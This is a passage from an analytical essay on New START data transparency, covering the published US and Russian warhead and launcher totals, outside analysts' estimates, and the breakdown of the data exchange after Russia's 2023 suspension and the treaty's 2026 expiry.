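Russia eventually published totals in May 2021, when its foreign ministry released the three New START figures for each country, according to Global Times' *Russia publishes data on Russian, U.S. strategic offensive arms under New START* (2021). These were the same six numbers as in the joint release, without any breakdown. Kristensen found no official detailed data on Russian forces when he looked at the 2017 figures, and there is no sign that Russia has published any since or ever declassified the size of its total stockpile.

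Moscow also used its releases to criticise the United States. *New START data as of September* (2021), a post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, notes that Moscow's statement on the September 2021 data repeated its concerns about the conversion of 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers. Adding these back would have put the United States at 897 launchers and bombers, above the limit of 800. Readers could find the numbers of converted tubes and bombers in the American data, so they could at least see what the dispute was about, but they had no similar data on Russia's own reductions.

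France and Britain were more open, but France's disclosure owed little to the United States. President Nicolas Sarkozy announced in March 2008, two years before the American release, that France would have fewer than 300 warheads. Britain's announcement looks more like a response. On 26 May 2010, three weeks after the Pentagon published its figures, Foreign Secretary William Hague told Parliament that the British stockpile would not exceed 225 warheads. But an NPT review conference was meeting in New York that month, so Britain had its own diplomatic reasons to make the announcement. Both countries gave an upper limit, while the United States gave an exact number for every year.

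Britain partly reversed its policy in March 2021. It raised the ceiling to 260 warheads and still published that figure, but said it would stop publishing the number of warheads available for use and the numbers of missiles and warheads on its submarines. The United States was withholding its own total at the time, but there is no evidence that this influenced the British decision.

By 2023 the trend was towards secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* described four of the nine nuclear-armed states as becoming less open, including the United States and Britain. It said only North Korea was in some sense becoming more open, by advertising its new weapons. In Truthout's *As Tensions Rise Globally, Experts Call for More Nuclear Transparency*, however, Kristensen said China had become somewhat less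 secretive as its arsenal grew.

### What openness gained and what it cost

Advocates had expected U.S. disclosure to influence other countries more than it did. In 2010, Kristensen predicted in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that the disclosure would put significant pressure on other nuclear powers. Russia may have felt some pressure, but it did not publish comparable data while the United States was releasing both its treaty tables and, with gaps, its stockpile total. U.S. disclosure was too uneven to show what steady openness would have done, though Russia's position in the treaty talks suggests that it would have refused to publish such data anyway.

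Steven Aftergood, who ran the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy, argued more cautiously in his petition for the 2020 figure that publication would send a valuable message even if other countries did not follow at once. The NPT commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and an American diplomat with current figures can show whether the stockpile is shrinking. On 6 June 2023, the same day the government rejected the request for the 2022 total, Ambassador Bruce Turner had to give the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva figures from 2020.

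This shows that secrecy was awkward for American diplomats, but not that the numbers ever changed another government's policy. The 2024 figures might not have impressed many governments, since the stockpile had fallen by only two warheads in three years and the United States had dismantled just 69 in the third, the fewest in any year since 1994.

The benefit to public debate is easier to show. Analysts had good estimates of the stockpile. Kristensen's 2010 estimate was off by only 87 warheads, and the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* reports that the federation's 2024 estimate was off by 40. Its dismantlement estimates were much less accurate. While the Trump administration was withholding the data, the federation estimated that the United States was dismantling 300 to 350 warheads a year. The actual figures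 were 243 in 2018, 284 in 2019 and 184 in 2020.

The official numbers also showed that the stockpile grew by 20 warheads in the year to September 2019. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* suggests that a new low-yield submarine warhead may explain the increase. Annual figures make it harder to expand an arsenal quietly, which gives voters an obvious reason to want them even if an administration does not.

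Opponents of disclosure ask why the United States should publish such information when its adversaries do not. Once it publishes the figures, it can no longer offer them in exchange for Russian ones. This objection is weak for the treaty tables, because Russia already received the same information, and more, through the database. Washington could have offered to keep the data from everyone else, but Koshelev had shown no interest in hiding American forces.

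The stockpile total is a better example for the opponents, since Russia had not received it. But an outside analyst could estimate it to within two percent, so the United States probably would not have gained much by trading it. In a treaty covering all warheads, Russia would have wanted the types and locations of the weapons and a way to check the total, and the United States still had all of these to bargain with.

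The deterrence argument against publishing a single national total is also weak. An enemy planning an attack would need to know where the warheads were and how quickly the United States could use them, and the fact sheets included neither. The argument would be stronger if the government had published the number of warheads at each base, but it chose not to.

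## How much could outsiders learn from the published totals?

Outsiders had no official tables of Russia's forces by weapon type, only the three joint totals. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* gives the first set, for 5 February 2011. The United States had 882 deployed delivery vehicles, 1,800 warheads, and 1,124 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The corresponding figures for Russia were 521, 1,537 and 865.

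### What the first totals showed

On these figures, 242 American and 344 Russian launchers and bombers were not deployed, so about a fifth of America's and two-fifths of Russia's were empty or out of service. The United States averaged 2.0 warheads per delivery vehicle and Russia averaged 3.0.

These averages include bombers, which the treaty counted as one warhead each. Kristensen subtracted 144 American bombers, which was his own estimate, and 76 Russian bombers, a figure that probably came from START I's last data. That leaves 1,656 warheads on 738 American missiles, or 2.2 per missile, and 1,461 on 445 Russian missiles, or 3.3 per missile. These averages don't show how many warheads a particular type of missile carried, since Russia's SS-25 carried one and its SS-18 could carry ten.

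Kristensen also concluded that Russia normally loaded its missiles with as many warheads as they could carry, while the United States left room for more. He and others had long suspected this, and the Russian total was close to what full loads would have produced.

The totals didn't show what Russia's 344 non-deployed items were or where they were. They might have been empty silos, trucks without missiles, or tubes on a submarine in overhaul. Kristensen thought they were mostly retired ICBMs and wanted to know whether Russia would destroy or store them.

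Outsiders could also easily misread what the totals covered. Kristensen included reserve Minuteman missiles and retired Peacekeepers among the 242 American items, although stored missiles did not count toward that total. The U.S. Department of State's detailed table for March 2012 divided the 228 non-deployed items into 108 empty ICBM launchers, 95 empty submarine tubes and 25 bombers. It listed 505 non-deployed missiles separately.

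### Why did Russia's warheads increase while its missiles decreased?

The next release covered 1 September 2011. According to the U.S. Department of State, Russia had 516 deployed delivery vehicles, five fewer than in February, but its warheads had risen by 29 to 1,566. That was 16 above the limit, which did not yet apply. Its launchers and bombers had risen by six to 871.

Many different changes could have produced these numbers. The three below are invented, but they use the usual loads of real Russian missiles:

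| Possible explanation | Change in delivery vehicles | Change in warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 17 RS-24s with three warheads each enter service, and 22 single-warhead SS-25s retire | +17 − 22 = −5 | +51 − 22 = +29 |
| A submarine returns from overhaul with 16 missiles of four warheads each, three RS-24s enter service, and four six-warhead SS-19s and 20 SS-25s retire | +16 + 3 − 4 − 20 = −5 | +64 + 9 − 24 − 20 = +29 |
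| Five SS-25s retire, and crews add 34 warheads to missiles already in service | −5 | −5 + 34 = +29 |

These explanations would have meant different things to a military planner. In the first, Russia was replacing old missiles quickly; in the second, most of the increase came from routine maintenance; and in the third, Russia had decided to put more warheads on the missiles it already had. The total for launchers and bombers does not help distinguish them, because Russia could also have built or destroyed empty launchers during those months.

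Outside information could rule out some explanations. Outsiders knew that Russia had put three RS-24s into service in August 2011, which would add nine warheads, so 17 new ones were unlikely. Kristensen agreed that the RS-24s explained only part of the increase. He listed other possible causes, including the retirement of SS-25s and changes in which submarines were operational, but could not say how much each had contributed. Under START I, the data would have listed the missiles by type and base.

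The following release was easier to explain. Between September 2011 and March 2012, Russia's totals fell by 22 delivery vehicles and 74 warheads. The submarine Ekaterinburg had gone into overhaul at the end of 2011, and its 16 missiles, with four warheads each, would account for 16 of the delivery vehicles and 64 of the warheads. That left six delivery vehicles and ten warheads to explain. But analysts learned about the overhaul from sources other than the published totals, and they had to assume that every missile had carried four warheads.

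### Why three totals are not enough

The difficulty is that there are more unknown quantities than totals. Suppose that a country has several types of missile. Let n₁, n₂ and so on be the number deployed of each type, and w₁, w₂ and so on the average number of warheads on each. Let B be the number of deployed bombers and E the number of non-deployed launchers and bombers. The three published totals are then:

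- Delivery vehicles = n₁ + n₂ + … + B
- Warheads = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + B
- Launchers and bombers = delivery vehicles + E

The third total gives only E, so the first two must supply everything about the deployed forces. With three types of missile, there are two equations and seven unknowns. The unknowns are the number and average load of each type of missile, and the number of bombers. If satellite images and other sources supply the numbers of missiles and bombers, the three average loads are still unknown, and there is only the warhead total to work them out from.

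For example, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that Russia's present ICBM force can carry 1,092 warheads but carries only about 892. Russia could have reached the lower figure by taking five warheads off each of its 40 SS-18s, or one off each of 200 RS-24s. The total would be the same, but to put the warheads back, Russia would have to open 40 missiles in the first case and 200 in the second.

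Outsiders can use a single warhead total to work out how many warheads each type of missile carries in two situations. In the first, the total equals the most that all the missiles could carry, so every missile must be full. Kristensen reached his conclusion about Russia in 2011 in roughly this way. In the second, outsiders already know the load of every type but one. This was true of the United States once each ICBM carried a single warhead and only the submarine missiles' loads were in doubt.

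### The series from 2011 to 2022

The totals were more useful as a series, because an analyst could see whether a change lasted. The table gives the first three releases and the last five that included Russia:

| Date | US delivery vehicles | US warheads | US launchers and bombers | Russian delivery vehicles | Russian warheads | Russian launchers and bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 882 | 1,800 | 1,124 | 521 | 1,537 | 865 |
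| September 2011 | 822 | 1,790 | 1,043 | 516 | 1,566 | 871 |
| March 2012 | 812 | 1,737 | 1,040 | 494 | 1,492 | 881 |
| September 2020 | 675 | 1,457 | 800 | 510 | 1,447 | 764 |
| March 2021 | 651 | 1,357 | 800 | 517 | 1,456 | 767 |
| September 2021 | 665 | 1,389 | 800 | 527 | 1,458 | 742 |
| March 2022 | 686 | 1,515 | 800 | 526 | 1,474 | 761 |
| September 2022 | 659 | 1,420 | 800 | 540 | 1,549 | 759 |

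The September 2020 figures follow from the changes reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*.

Over the whole period, the United States cut 223 deployed delivery vehicles and 380 warheads. Russia ended with 19 more delivery vehicles and 12 more warheads than it started with, though it had 106 fewer launchers and bombers. In 2011, Kristensen thought Russia might have only about 400 delivery vehicles by 2018 as it retired its older missiles. Anyone could see from the official totals that this had not happened.

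Comparing only two releases could be misleading. When Russia's warhead total rose in the mid-2010s, The Washington Times described a build-up, and an unnamed American official told the newspaper that Russia was "doubling their warhead output". The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data Shows Russian Increases and US Decreases* attributed the rise to temporary fluctuations while Russia replaced its Soviet-era weapons, and predicted that Russia would meet the limit by 2018. At the time, Russia had 521 deployed delivery vehicles, the same number as in February 2011. Russia's cut of 235 warheads in the year to September 2017 supported the federation's explanation.

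American totals fluctuated too. In the six months to March 2022, the United States added 21 deployed delivery vehicles and 126 warheads, reaching its highest warhead total since 2015. The Federation of American Scientists' *Amidst Nuclear Saber Rattling, New START Treaty Demonstrates Importance* suggests that the totals rose because the submarine USS Wyoming had finished refuelling. A submarine with 20 missiles carrying four or five warheads each would account for 80 to 100 of the added warheads. Without that explanation, a reader might have suspected a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had just begun. By September the warhead total had fallen by 95.

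### How close did outside estimates come?

The best-known estimates come from the Nuclear Notebook, a regular column that the federation's researchers write for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. The researchers use government statements, budgets, declassified documents, treaty data, news reports, industry publications and commercial satellite images. They compare these sources with one another and, where possible, with what officials tell them privately.

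While New START data was available, the researchers also used the totals to estimate how Russia had divided its weapons, so their later estimates could not serve as an independent check on the official figures. The first release of New START totals was a better test, because START I's data had stopped in 2009 and the researchers had no earlier New START totals to use.

The estimates were close to the official totals. Kristensen had counted 534 deployed Russian delivery vehicles, 13 more than the official total, and he thought the difference might come from submarines that were not carrying all their missiles. His estimate for warheads on Russian missiles was off by 122, or about 8 percent. His warhead figures for the United States added up to within four of the official 1,800.

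Larger differences usually came from the counting rules. Unlike the treaty, the Notebook counts weapons stored at bomber bases as deployed if crews could quickly load them onto aircraft. SIPRI also includes about 100 American bombs in Europe, which New START did not cover. The following table shows roughly how much of each difference these rules explain:

| Comparison | Official warheads | Estimated warheads | Difference | Due to counting rules |
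|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, February 2011 | 1,800 | 1,950 | 150 | Nearly all |
| Russia, February 2011 | 1,537 | 2,430 | 893 | About 770 |
| United States, last official total (March 2023) and January 2026 estimate | 1,419 | 1,770 | 351 | Nearly all |
| Russia, last official total (September 2022) and January 2026 estimate | 1,549 | 1,796 | 247 | About 140 |

The figure of 770 for Russia in 2011 holds only if Kristensen's estimate for missiles was 122 too high, not too low. If so, the Notebook's total included nearly 850 bomber weapons, which the treaty counted as 76.

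In the latest American comparison, Kristensen and Korda's figure consists of 1,370 warheads on missiles, 300 weapons at American bomber bases and about 100 bombs in Europe. Leaving out the bombs in Europe and replacing the 300 weapons with one warhead for each of about 50 deployed bombers gives almost exactly the official 1,419. They probably started from the official number, so the match does not show that they could have worked it out independently.

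The rules do not account for about 110 warheads in the latest Russian comparison. Russia may have added some of them after September 2022, and others may come from errors in the estimate.

### When official data corrected an estimate

An estimate can match a published total even when its parts are wrong. In 2011 Kristensen divided the American force into 450 ICBMs and 288 submarine missiles, and assumed the remaining 144 delivery vehicles were bombers. He gave the ICBMs about 500 warheads and the submarine missiles 1,152, or four each. With one warhead for each bomber, the sum is 1,796.

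The official table for March 2012 listed 449 ICBMs, 241 submarine missiles and 122 bombers. Kristensen had allowed for 48 empty submarine tubes, but the table showed 95. Some of the difference could have arisen after February 2011. But if the Navy already had only about 241 missiles deployed then, the other delivery vehicles must have included about 190 bombers, and the submarine missiles would have carried about 4.6 warheads each. Kristensen would have overestimated the number of submarine missiles and underestimated the warheads on each, and the two errors would have nearly cancelled out.

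A later change in the totals fits this explanation. The number of American delivery vehicles fell by 60 between February and September 2011, and Kristensen suggested that the Air Force had removed nuclear equipment from bombers that no longer had a nuclear role. When the March 2012 data came out, he gave figures that put the number of deployed bombers in September at 125. A drop from about 190 to 125 would explain the whole change, whereas a drop from 144 would explain less than a third of it.

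The American tables let outsiders find mistakes like this. They also helped Kristensen show in late 2012 that apparent American reductions came mostly from overhauls and bombers without a nuclear mission. Without such tables, similar errors in an estimate of Russia's forces could have gone unnoticed.

Even for American forces, estimates were less certain until the detailed tables came out. To interpret the March 2022 total, the federation assumed that the numbers of ICBMs and bombers had not changed since September. It concluded that the submarines carried 1,068 warheads on roughly 220 missiles. But the total for delivery vehicles had risen by 21, so under that assumption there should have been about 240 submarine missiles, with an average load of about 4.5 warheads instead of 4.9.

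Outsiders can also present their figures in the format of an official declaration. UNIDIR's *A New START Model for Transparency in Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) includes model data exchanges for all five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which show that other countries could use New START's format. A government would still have to supply its own figures before anyone could hold it to them.

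### Are estimates of Russia less certain now?

Russia's last official totals are from September 2022. The Notebook's estimates for the two most recent years are in the table below. The 2025 figures come from *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

| Russian warheads | Early 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On ICBMs | 870 | 892 |
| On submarine missiles | 640 | 704 |
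| At bomber bases | Slightly over 200 | 200 |
| **Deployed strategic warheads** | **1,718** | **1,796** |
| Strategic warheads in storage | 1,114 | 810 |
| Non-strategic warheads | 1,477 | 1,794 |
| **Military stockpile** | **4,309** | **4,400** |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,150 | 1,020 |
| **Total inventory** | **5,459** | **5,420** |

The stockpile estimate rose by only 91, but the estimate for stored strategic warheads fell by 304 and the one for non-strategic warheads rose by 317. Non-strategic weapons are shorter-range weapons that New START did not cover. Much of this change followed a March 2026 statement by US Strategic Command that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, with 2,600 for strategic forces and up to 2,000 for shorter-range forces. This was the American government's first published estimate of the Russian total in more than three decades.

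Kristensen and colleagues now estimate 2,606 strategic warheads, down from 2,832 in 2025, which brings them very close to the military's figure. They also had to raise their estimate for non-strategic warheads to come closer to the military's overall total. They do not simply adopt the official numbers. They warn that the American military tends to prefer high estimates when assessing threats, and they think the true total is below 4,600.

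The estimate for deployed warheads has had no such check since 2022. The Notebook's figure of 704 warheads on submarines depends heavily on assumptions. Russia has 13 missile submarines with 16 missiles each. If two are in maintenance and every missile on the others carries four warheads, the total is 704. Another submarine in maintenance would lower it by 64. The missiles on the seven available Borei-class submarines can carry six warheads each, and loading them fully would raise the total by 224.

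When Russia published a national total, analysts could reject estimates that did not add up to it. Now they have only the number of warheads the missiles could carry and Russia's statements that it would stay within the treaty's limits. The Notebook estimates that Russia has enough warheads to put 2,020 on its ICBMs and available submarine missiles, 424 more than it has deployed on them.

Launchers are easier to follow. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, satellite images showed seven destroyed Tu-95 bombers. Images can be more reliable than official statements. In December 2025 the commander of Russia's missile forces announced that the last RS-24 had gone into its silo at Kozelsk, but images from March 2026 showed that work on two of the silos there had not begun. Neither satellite images nor official statements like these show how many warheads a loaded missile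 carries.

The 2025 Notebook said confidence in its strategic estimates was decreasing, and the 2026 edition predicts that it will decrease further without new disclosures. Old totals also become less useful as Russia replaces its missiles. At Tatishchevo, for example, it has begun replacing single-warhead missiles with RS-24s that can carry three. But New START never required Russia to declare its non-strategic warheads, so uncertainty about those has other causes.

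Published estimates can agree because they share a source, so their agreement is limited evidence that they are accurate. Kristensen and Korda's chapter for SIPRI gives the same figures as the Notebook, 1,796 deployed warheads and 4,400 stockpiled, because the two researchers contribute to both. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* also takes its number of deployed Russian warheads, 1,718, from the Federation of American Scientists. The Notebook warns that reports may keep citing one another until a single estimate looks like several.

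These estimates are also too imprecise to show whether Russia stayed within New START's warhead limit. The 2026 Notebook estimates 1,596 warheads on missiles. The treaty counted one warhead per bomber, so Russia's roughly 60 bombers would bring the total to around 1,650, about 100 above the limit. The Notebook nevertheless says that Russia appears to have remained below the limits. The American government was also uncertain, despite having its own satellites and intelligence. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number at times.

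## What happened to the exchange after Russia suspended the treaty?

The exchange broke down in stages, starting with the inspections. No American inspector had counted the warheads on a Russian missile since early 2020. The State Department's last Russian warhead figures dated from September 2022, so it could not tell whether Russia had exceeded the warhead limit in 2024.

### How the inspections stopped

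In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic, having carried out 328 by then. They kept exchanging data and notifications, and Russia sent five more six-monthly updates from September 2020 to September 2022, but American inspectors could not visit bases to check the warhead numbers in them.

The United States decided in June 2022 not to renew the pause. On 8 August it told Russia it intended to carry out an inspection, and within a day Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. The treaty's Protocol allowed temporary exemptions, but the State Department replied that the clause covered specific conditions at a specific facility, and that Russia had cited no such conditions.

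Russia said the sanctions that followed its invasion of Ukraine kept it from inspecting American bases, while the United States could still inspect Russian ones. TASS lists a ban on flights carrying Russian inspectors, trouble with transit visas and difficulty paying for services. According to *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023), the Biden administration answered that Russian inspectors had the visas they needed, had usable routes for their aircraft, and could also fly commercially.

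Russia never tested whether travel problems would prevent a visit. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) notes that Russia had not announced one since 25 February 2020. The problems may have been real, but the evidence for them would be much better if Russia had requested a visit and the United States had failed to accommodate it.

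The Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) was the obvious place to settle this, and the two sides had scheduled a session in Cairo for late November 2022. Russia called it off at most a few days beforehand, citing the "extremely negative situation in Russian-American relations". The Protocol required the session to take place within 45 days of the date originally requested, but Russia refused to reschedule it.

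On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and refusing to meet. This was the first time the United States had accused Russia of breaching New START, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023).

The department thought Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022 (Bugos, 2023, *Russia Suspends New START*), but warned that it could not verify this properly without inspections. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads for September 2022, one below the limit.

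### Why Russia suspended the treaty

On 8 February the Russian Foreign Ministry rejected the American findings and affirmed its "unwavering commitment" to New START. On 21 February President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, though not withdrawing. He signed the law on 28 February. Russia informed the United States the same day and stopped sending the notifications the treaty required, but it promised to stay within the numerical limits.

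The Foreign Ministry gave two legal reasons. It accused the United States of a material breach, meaning a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend a treaty. The basis was Moscow's old complaint that the United States had converted the 56 submarine tubes and 41 B-52H bombers in a way that Russian inspectors could not confirm. The ministry also claimed a fundamental change of circumstances. It argued that the treaty's preamble was based on a certain respect for each other's security, and that Washington was now openly seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine.

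The State Department replied that it had exhibited the converted tubes and bombers and that Russia could examine them as the treaty allowed. It also said the war did not excuse Russia from its obligations.

Russia's complaints do not match what it stopped doing. The dispute over converted launchers was about the limits, which Russia said it would keep. The travel restrictions affected inspections but did not prevent Russia from sending a database to Washington. Russia could answer that it had suspended the whole treaty and was observing the limits voluntarily. But it had stayed in the treaty for years despite the dispute over conversions, and had declared its commitment to the treaty less than two weeks before the suspension.

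The military objection to inspections was stronger. Ukraine had tried to strike some of the bases that American inspectors wanted to visit, and Moscow alleged that the United States had helped. It called the inspection requests "insane" and "openly cynical". Few governments at war would welcome inspectors from a country arming the enemy. This is a good reason to refuse visits, but a weaker one to withhold the number of warheads at a base whose coordinates the United States already had.

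Putin set mostly political conditions for resuming treaty activities. The United States would have to end its support for Ukraine, and arms control talks would have to cover British and French weapons. The Russian Foreign Ministry said the suspension "could be reversible" if Washington worked for general de-escalation, according to Interfax's *Decision to suspend New START could be reversible*. Heather Williams, an American analyst whom Bugos quotes, thought Russia had probably tried to use the treaty as leverage over Ukraine and failed.

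If so, Russia had a reason to withhold information while keeping to the limits. Korda and Kristensen estimated that month that both countries' deployed strategic forces would roughly double if they fully loaded their missiles and bombers, and that the United States would then have more deployable strategic warheads than Russia. Abandoning the limits could have started an arms race in which Russia was at a disadvantage. Withholding the data put some pressure on the United States without risking such a race.

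### How the United States responded

The treaty had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. On 14 March 2023 the United States told Russia in a diplomatic note that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia was still bound by all the obligations it had stopped fulfilling. The United States then had to decide how to handle its own obligations.

The United States chose countermeasures. International law lets a state respond to a breach by withholding something it would otherwise owe, as long as the response is proportionate and reversible and aims to bring the other side back into compliance. Both governments eventually withheld the same kinds of data, but Russia claimed that the treaty no longer applied, while the United States claimed that it still applied to both.

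The next six-monthly update was due on 30 March. After confirming that Russia would not send its data, the United States withheld its own. It kept sending notifications about individual missiles and launchers, although it had received none from Russia since 28 February.

On 15 May 2023 the State Department published three American totals for 1 March: 1,419 warheads, 662 deployed delivery vehicles, and 800 launchers and bombers. These had hardly changed since September, when the United States had one more warhead and three fewer deployed delivery vehicles. The department's fact sheet listed Russia's figures as "Not provided".

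The State Department described the three totals as a small portion of the data it had withheld from Russia in March. Under New START, the Russian government had always received far more American data than the public, but for March 2023 it received the same three numbers as everyone else.

According to The Moscow Times, Washington said that openness reduced the risk of misperception and costly arms races, and urged Moscow to return to the treaty. Teasdale (2023) argued in *U.S. Release of Nuclear Data Promotes New START Transparency Amid Nuclear Tension* that by publishing its figures, the United States made it harder for Russia to claim that both countries were equally responsible for the treaty's decline. Publishing them may have helped the United States diplomatically with other governments, but Russia did not publish any figures in return.

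Officials from the two countries met again in late May. A State Department official said that Moscow "refused to change their current course", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. On 1 June the United States announced three more countermeasures:

- It stopped sending notifications about the status and location of missiles, launchers and other items under the treaty.
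- It revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, denied pending applications, and withdrew the standing clearances for their aircraft.
- It said it would not provide telemetry from its missile tests.

For about three months, Russia had been able to follow changes in American forces while the United States received nothing comparable. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the new measures would ensure that Russia did not benefit from a treaty it refused to follow. They did so, but they did not bring Russia back into compliance, which is the legal purpose of a countermeasure.

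Losing the other side's data probably put less pressure on Moscow than on Washington. Russian analysts could still consult American budgets, congressional testimony and a decade of detailed tables on American forces. American analysts had much less public information about Russia, so they depended more on the confidential exchange.

### Which messages stopped and which continued

The table shows where the exchange stood after June 2023.

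| Exchange | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Refused them from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023 |
| BCC sessions | Refused to meet from November 2022 | Proposed an emergency session in March 2023, which Russia rejected |
| Six-monthly data | Last sent for September 2022 | Last sent for September 2022 |
| Notifications of changes and movements | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
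| Telemetry | Refused to discuss an exchange | Said in June 2023 that it would send none |
| Notices of missile launches | Continued | Continued |
| Notices of major exercises | Continued | Continued |

Separate agreements required the two kinds of notice that continued. A 1988 agreement requires each side to announce launches of ICBMs and SLBMs, and a 1989 agreement covers major exercises by strategic forces. New START also required launch notices, but the 1988 agreement remained in force regardless of the treaty's status.

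The two governments also had a practical reason to keep sending launch notifications. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko explains that advance notice lets radar and satellite crews recognise a test, which makes them less likely to mistake it for an attack. The launching country benefits as much as the one watching, because a mistake could bring retaliation.

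A notice that a missile has moved to a repair plant, by contrast, mainly helps the other side check compliance, so the missile's owner loses little by withholding it. This difference, as much as the separate agreements, may explain why the launch notices survived.

### What the compliance reports could not say

The Senate's resolution of ratification still required the State Department to report each January on Russian reductions and compliance. The department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024 gives exact figures for the United States, which eliminated six Minuteman III missiles and the first stages of eight Trident missiles that year. The department could not provide totals or details of reductions for Russia.

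According to the report, Russian data would have helped because each update would have given the total number of warheads on ICBMs and on SLBMs, and the number at each missile and submarine base open to inspection. That description confirms that the database listed warheads by base, which the department's 2010 analysis had left slightly unclear. Notifications would also have shown when warheads left the count because a missile was removed from its launcher or a submarine went into long-term maintenance.

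Small changes like these mattered because Russia's last declared total was only one warhead below the limit. If a Russian submarine had returned from an overhaul with 16 missiles carrying four warheads each, and nothing else had changed since September 2022, the total would have risen from 1,549 to 1,613, which is 63 over the limit. Russia could have avoided this by first removing warheads elsewhere, but an American analyst without data or inspections might not have known whether it had.

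The department did have high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. It could not certify that Russia was complying with the treaty, but it did not find that Russia's violations threatened American national security. A classified annex gave senators more information about the findings.

The report says the lost inspections and updates "would not have eliminated all uncertainty" about the number of Russian warheads, but would have been uniquely valuable. Russian officials preparing a declaration would also have known that inspectors might expose a false number, which gave them a reason to declare honestly.

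The United States raised its concerns with Russia several times. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it intended to stay within the treaty's limits, but it declined to discuss the concerns or provide any information. The United States again had to rely on Russia's promise and U.S. intelligence, much as it had under the Moscow Treaty.

### Why the public lost the Russian totals

Once Russia stopped sending data to Washington, the public stopped receiving Russia's totals. Article VII had allowed the United States to publish three numbers for Russia without asking permission, but it had new numbers to publish only while Russia supplied them through the confidential exchange.

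Russia could still have published the totals itself, as its foreign ministry had done in 2021. The totals would have revealed nothing about individual bases, and Moscow had accepted the release of the same three figures for more than a decade. Publishing them would have supported its claim to be observing the limits, but it would also have released some of the information Russia was withholding to put pressure on Washington.

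The United States published its totals for March 2023 after the exchange stopped, which shows that a government can keep publishing without one. But such openness is fragile, because the treaty did not require the United States to publish its own figures. The United States has released no newer treaty totals.

More generous release rules would not have prevented the breakdown, but they would have left outsiders better informed afterwards. Under START I's rules, either government could have published the September 2022 data for every base after three months. Analysts would then have had a detailed starting point for their later estimates, instead of three numbers for the whole of Russia.

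The American government had the base figures, but because it insisted that New START was still in force, Article VII presumably still barred it from publishing the Russian data it had already received. Publication would have required Moscow's agreement in the BCC, where Moscow refused to meet.

A reciprocal exchange encourages each side to keep reporting, because a government that stops would probably lose the other's data. This works badly when one government thinks it can manage without that data or cares more about something else, as Russia did about Ukraine in 2023. Withholding information was also an attractive way to protest because, unlike building or destroying missiles, it cost little and was easy to reverse.

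### The treaty's expiry and the diplomacy of 2026

In September 2025, Putin proposed that both countries observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, but he did not propose resuming inspections or data updates. Each side would still have had to judge the other's compliance from its own intelligence.

Trump liked the idea but wanted a different treaty. In January 2026 he said the United States would reach a "better agreement" that included other countries. His administration justified letting New START expire by calling it obsolete without China, according to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). China refused to join such talks because its arsenal was much smaller. Russia wanted any new treaty to take account of British and French weapons.

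On 3 February, two days before the treaty expired, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said the conditions for a meaningful dialogue did not exist unless Washington changed its general approach to Russia. The expiry ended the legal dispute over the suspension, because neither side still had a duty under New START to send data. The launch notices did not depend on the treaty. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, published that November, says the two countries were still carrying out a range of risk-reduction measures agreed during the Cold War.

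In the first months, the two sides may have informally agreed to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a future agreement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions this reported "handshake deal", but neither government seems to have confirmed it, and the talks it was supposed to allow did not follow.

In June, Ryabkov said Moscow saw some signals that Washington was willing to discuss strategic stability, possibly with Russia alone, but that no such dialogue was under way, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). In July, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the United States for the treaty's end and accused it of wanting to be free to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", as Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) translates it. He probably meant the stored warheads that the United States could load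 onto its missiles.

Six months after the treaty expired, a source told the newspaper Kommersant that there was still no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 5 August 2026).

The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In the fourth and last point of their joint statement, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. That point sets no limits on any country's forces and does not mention data, inspections or a date for talks.

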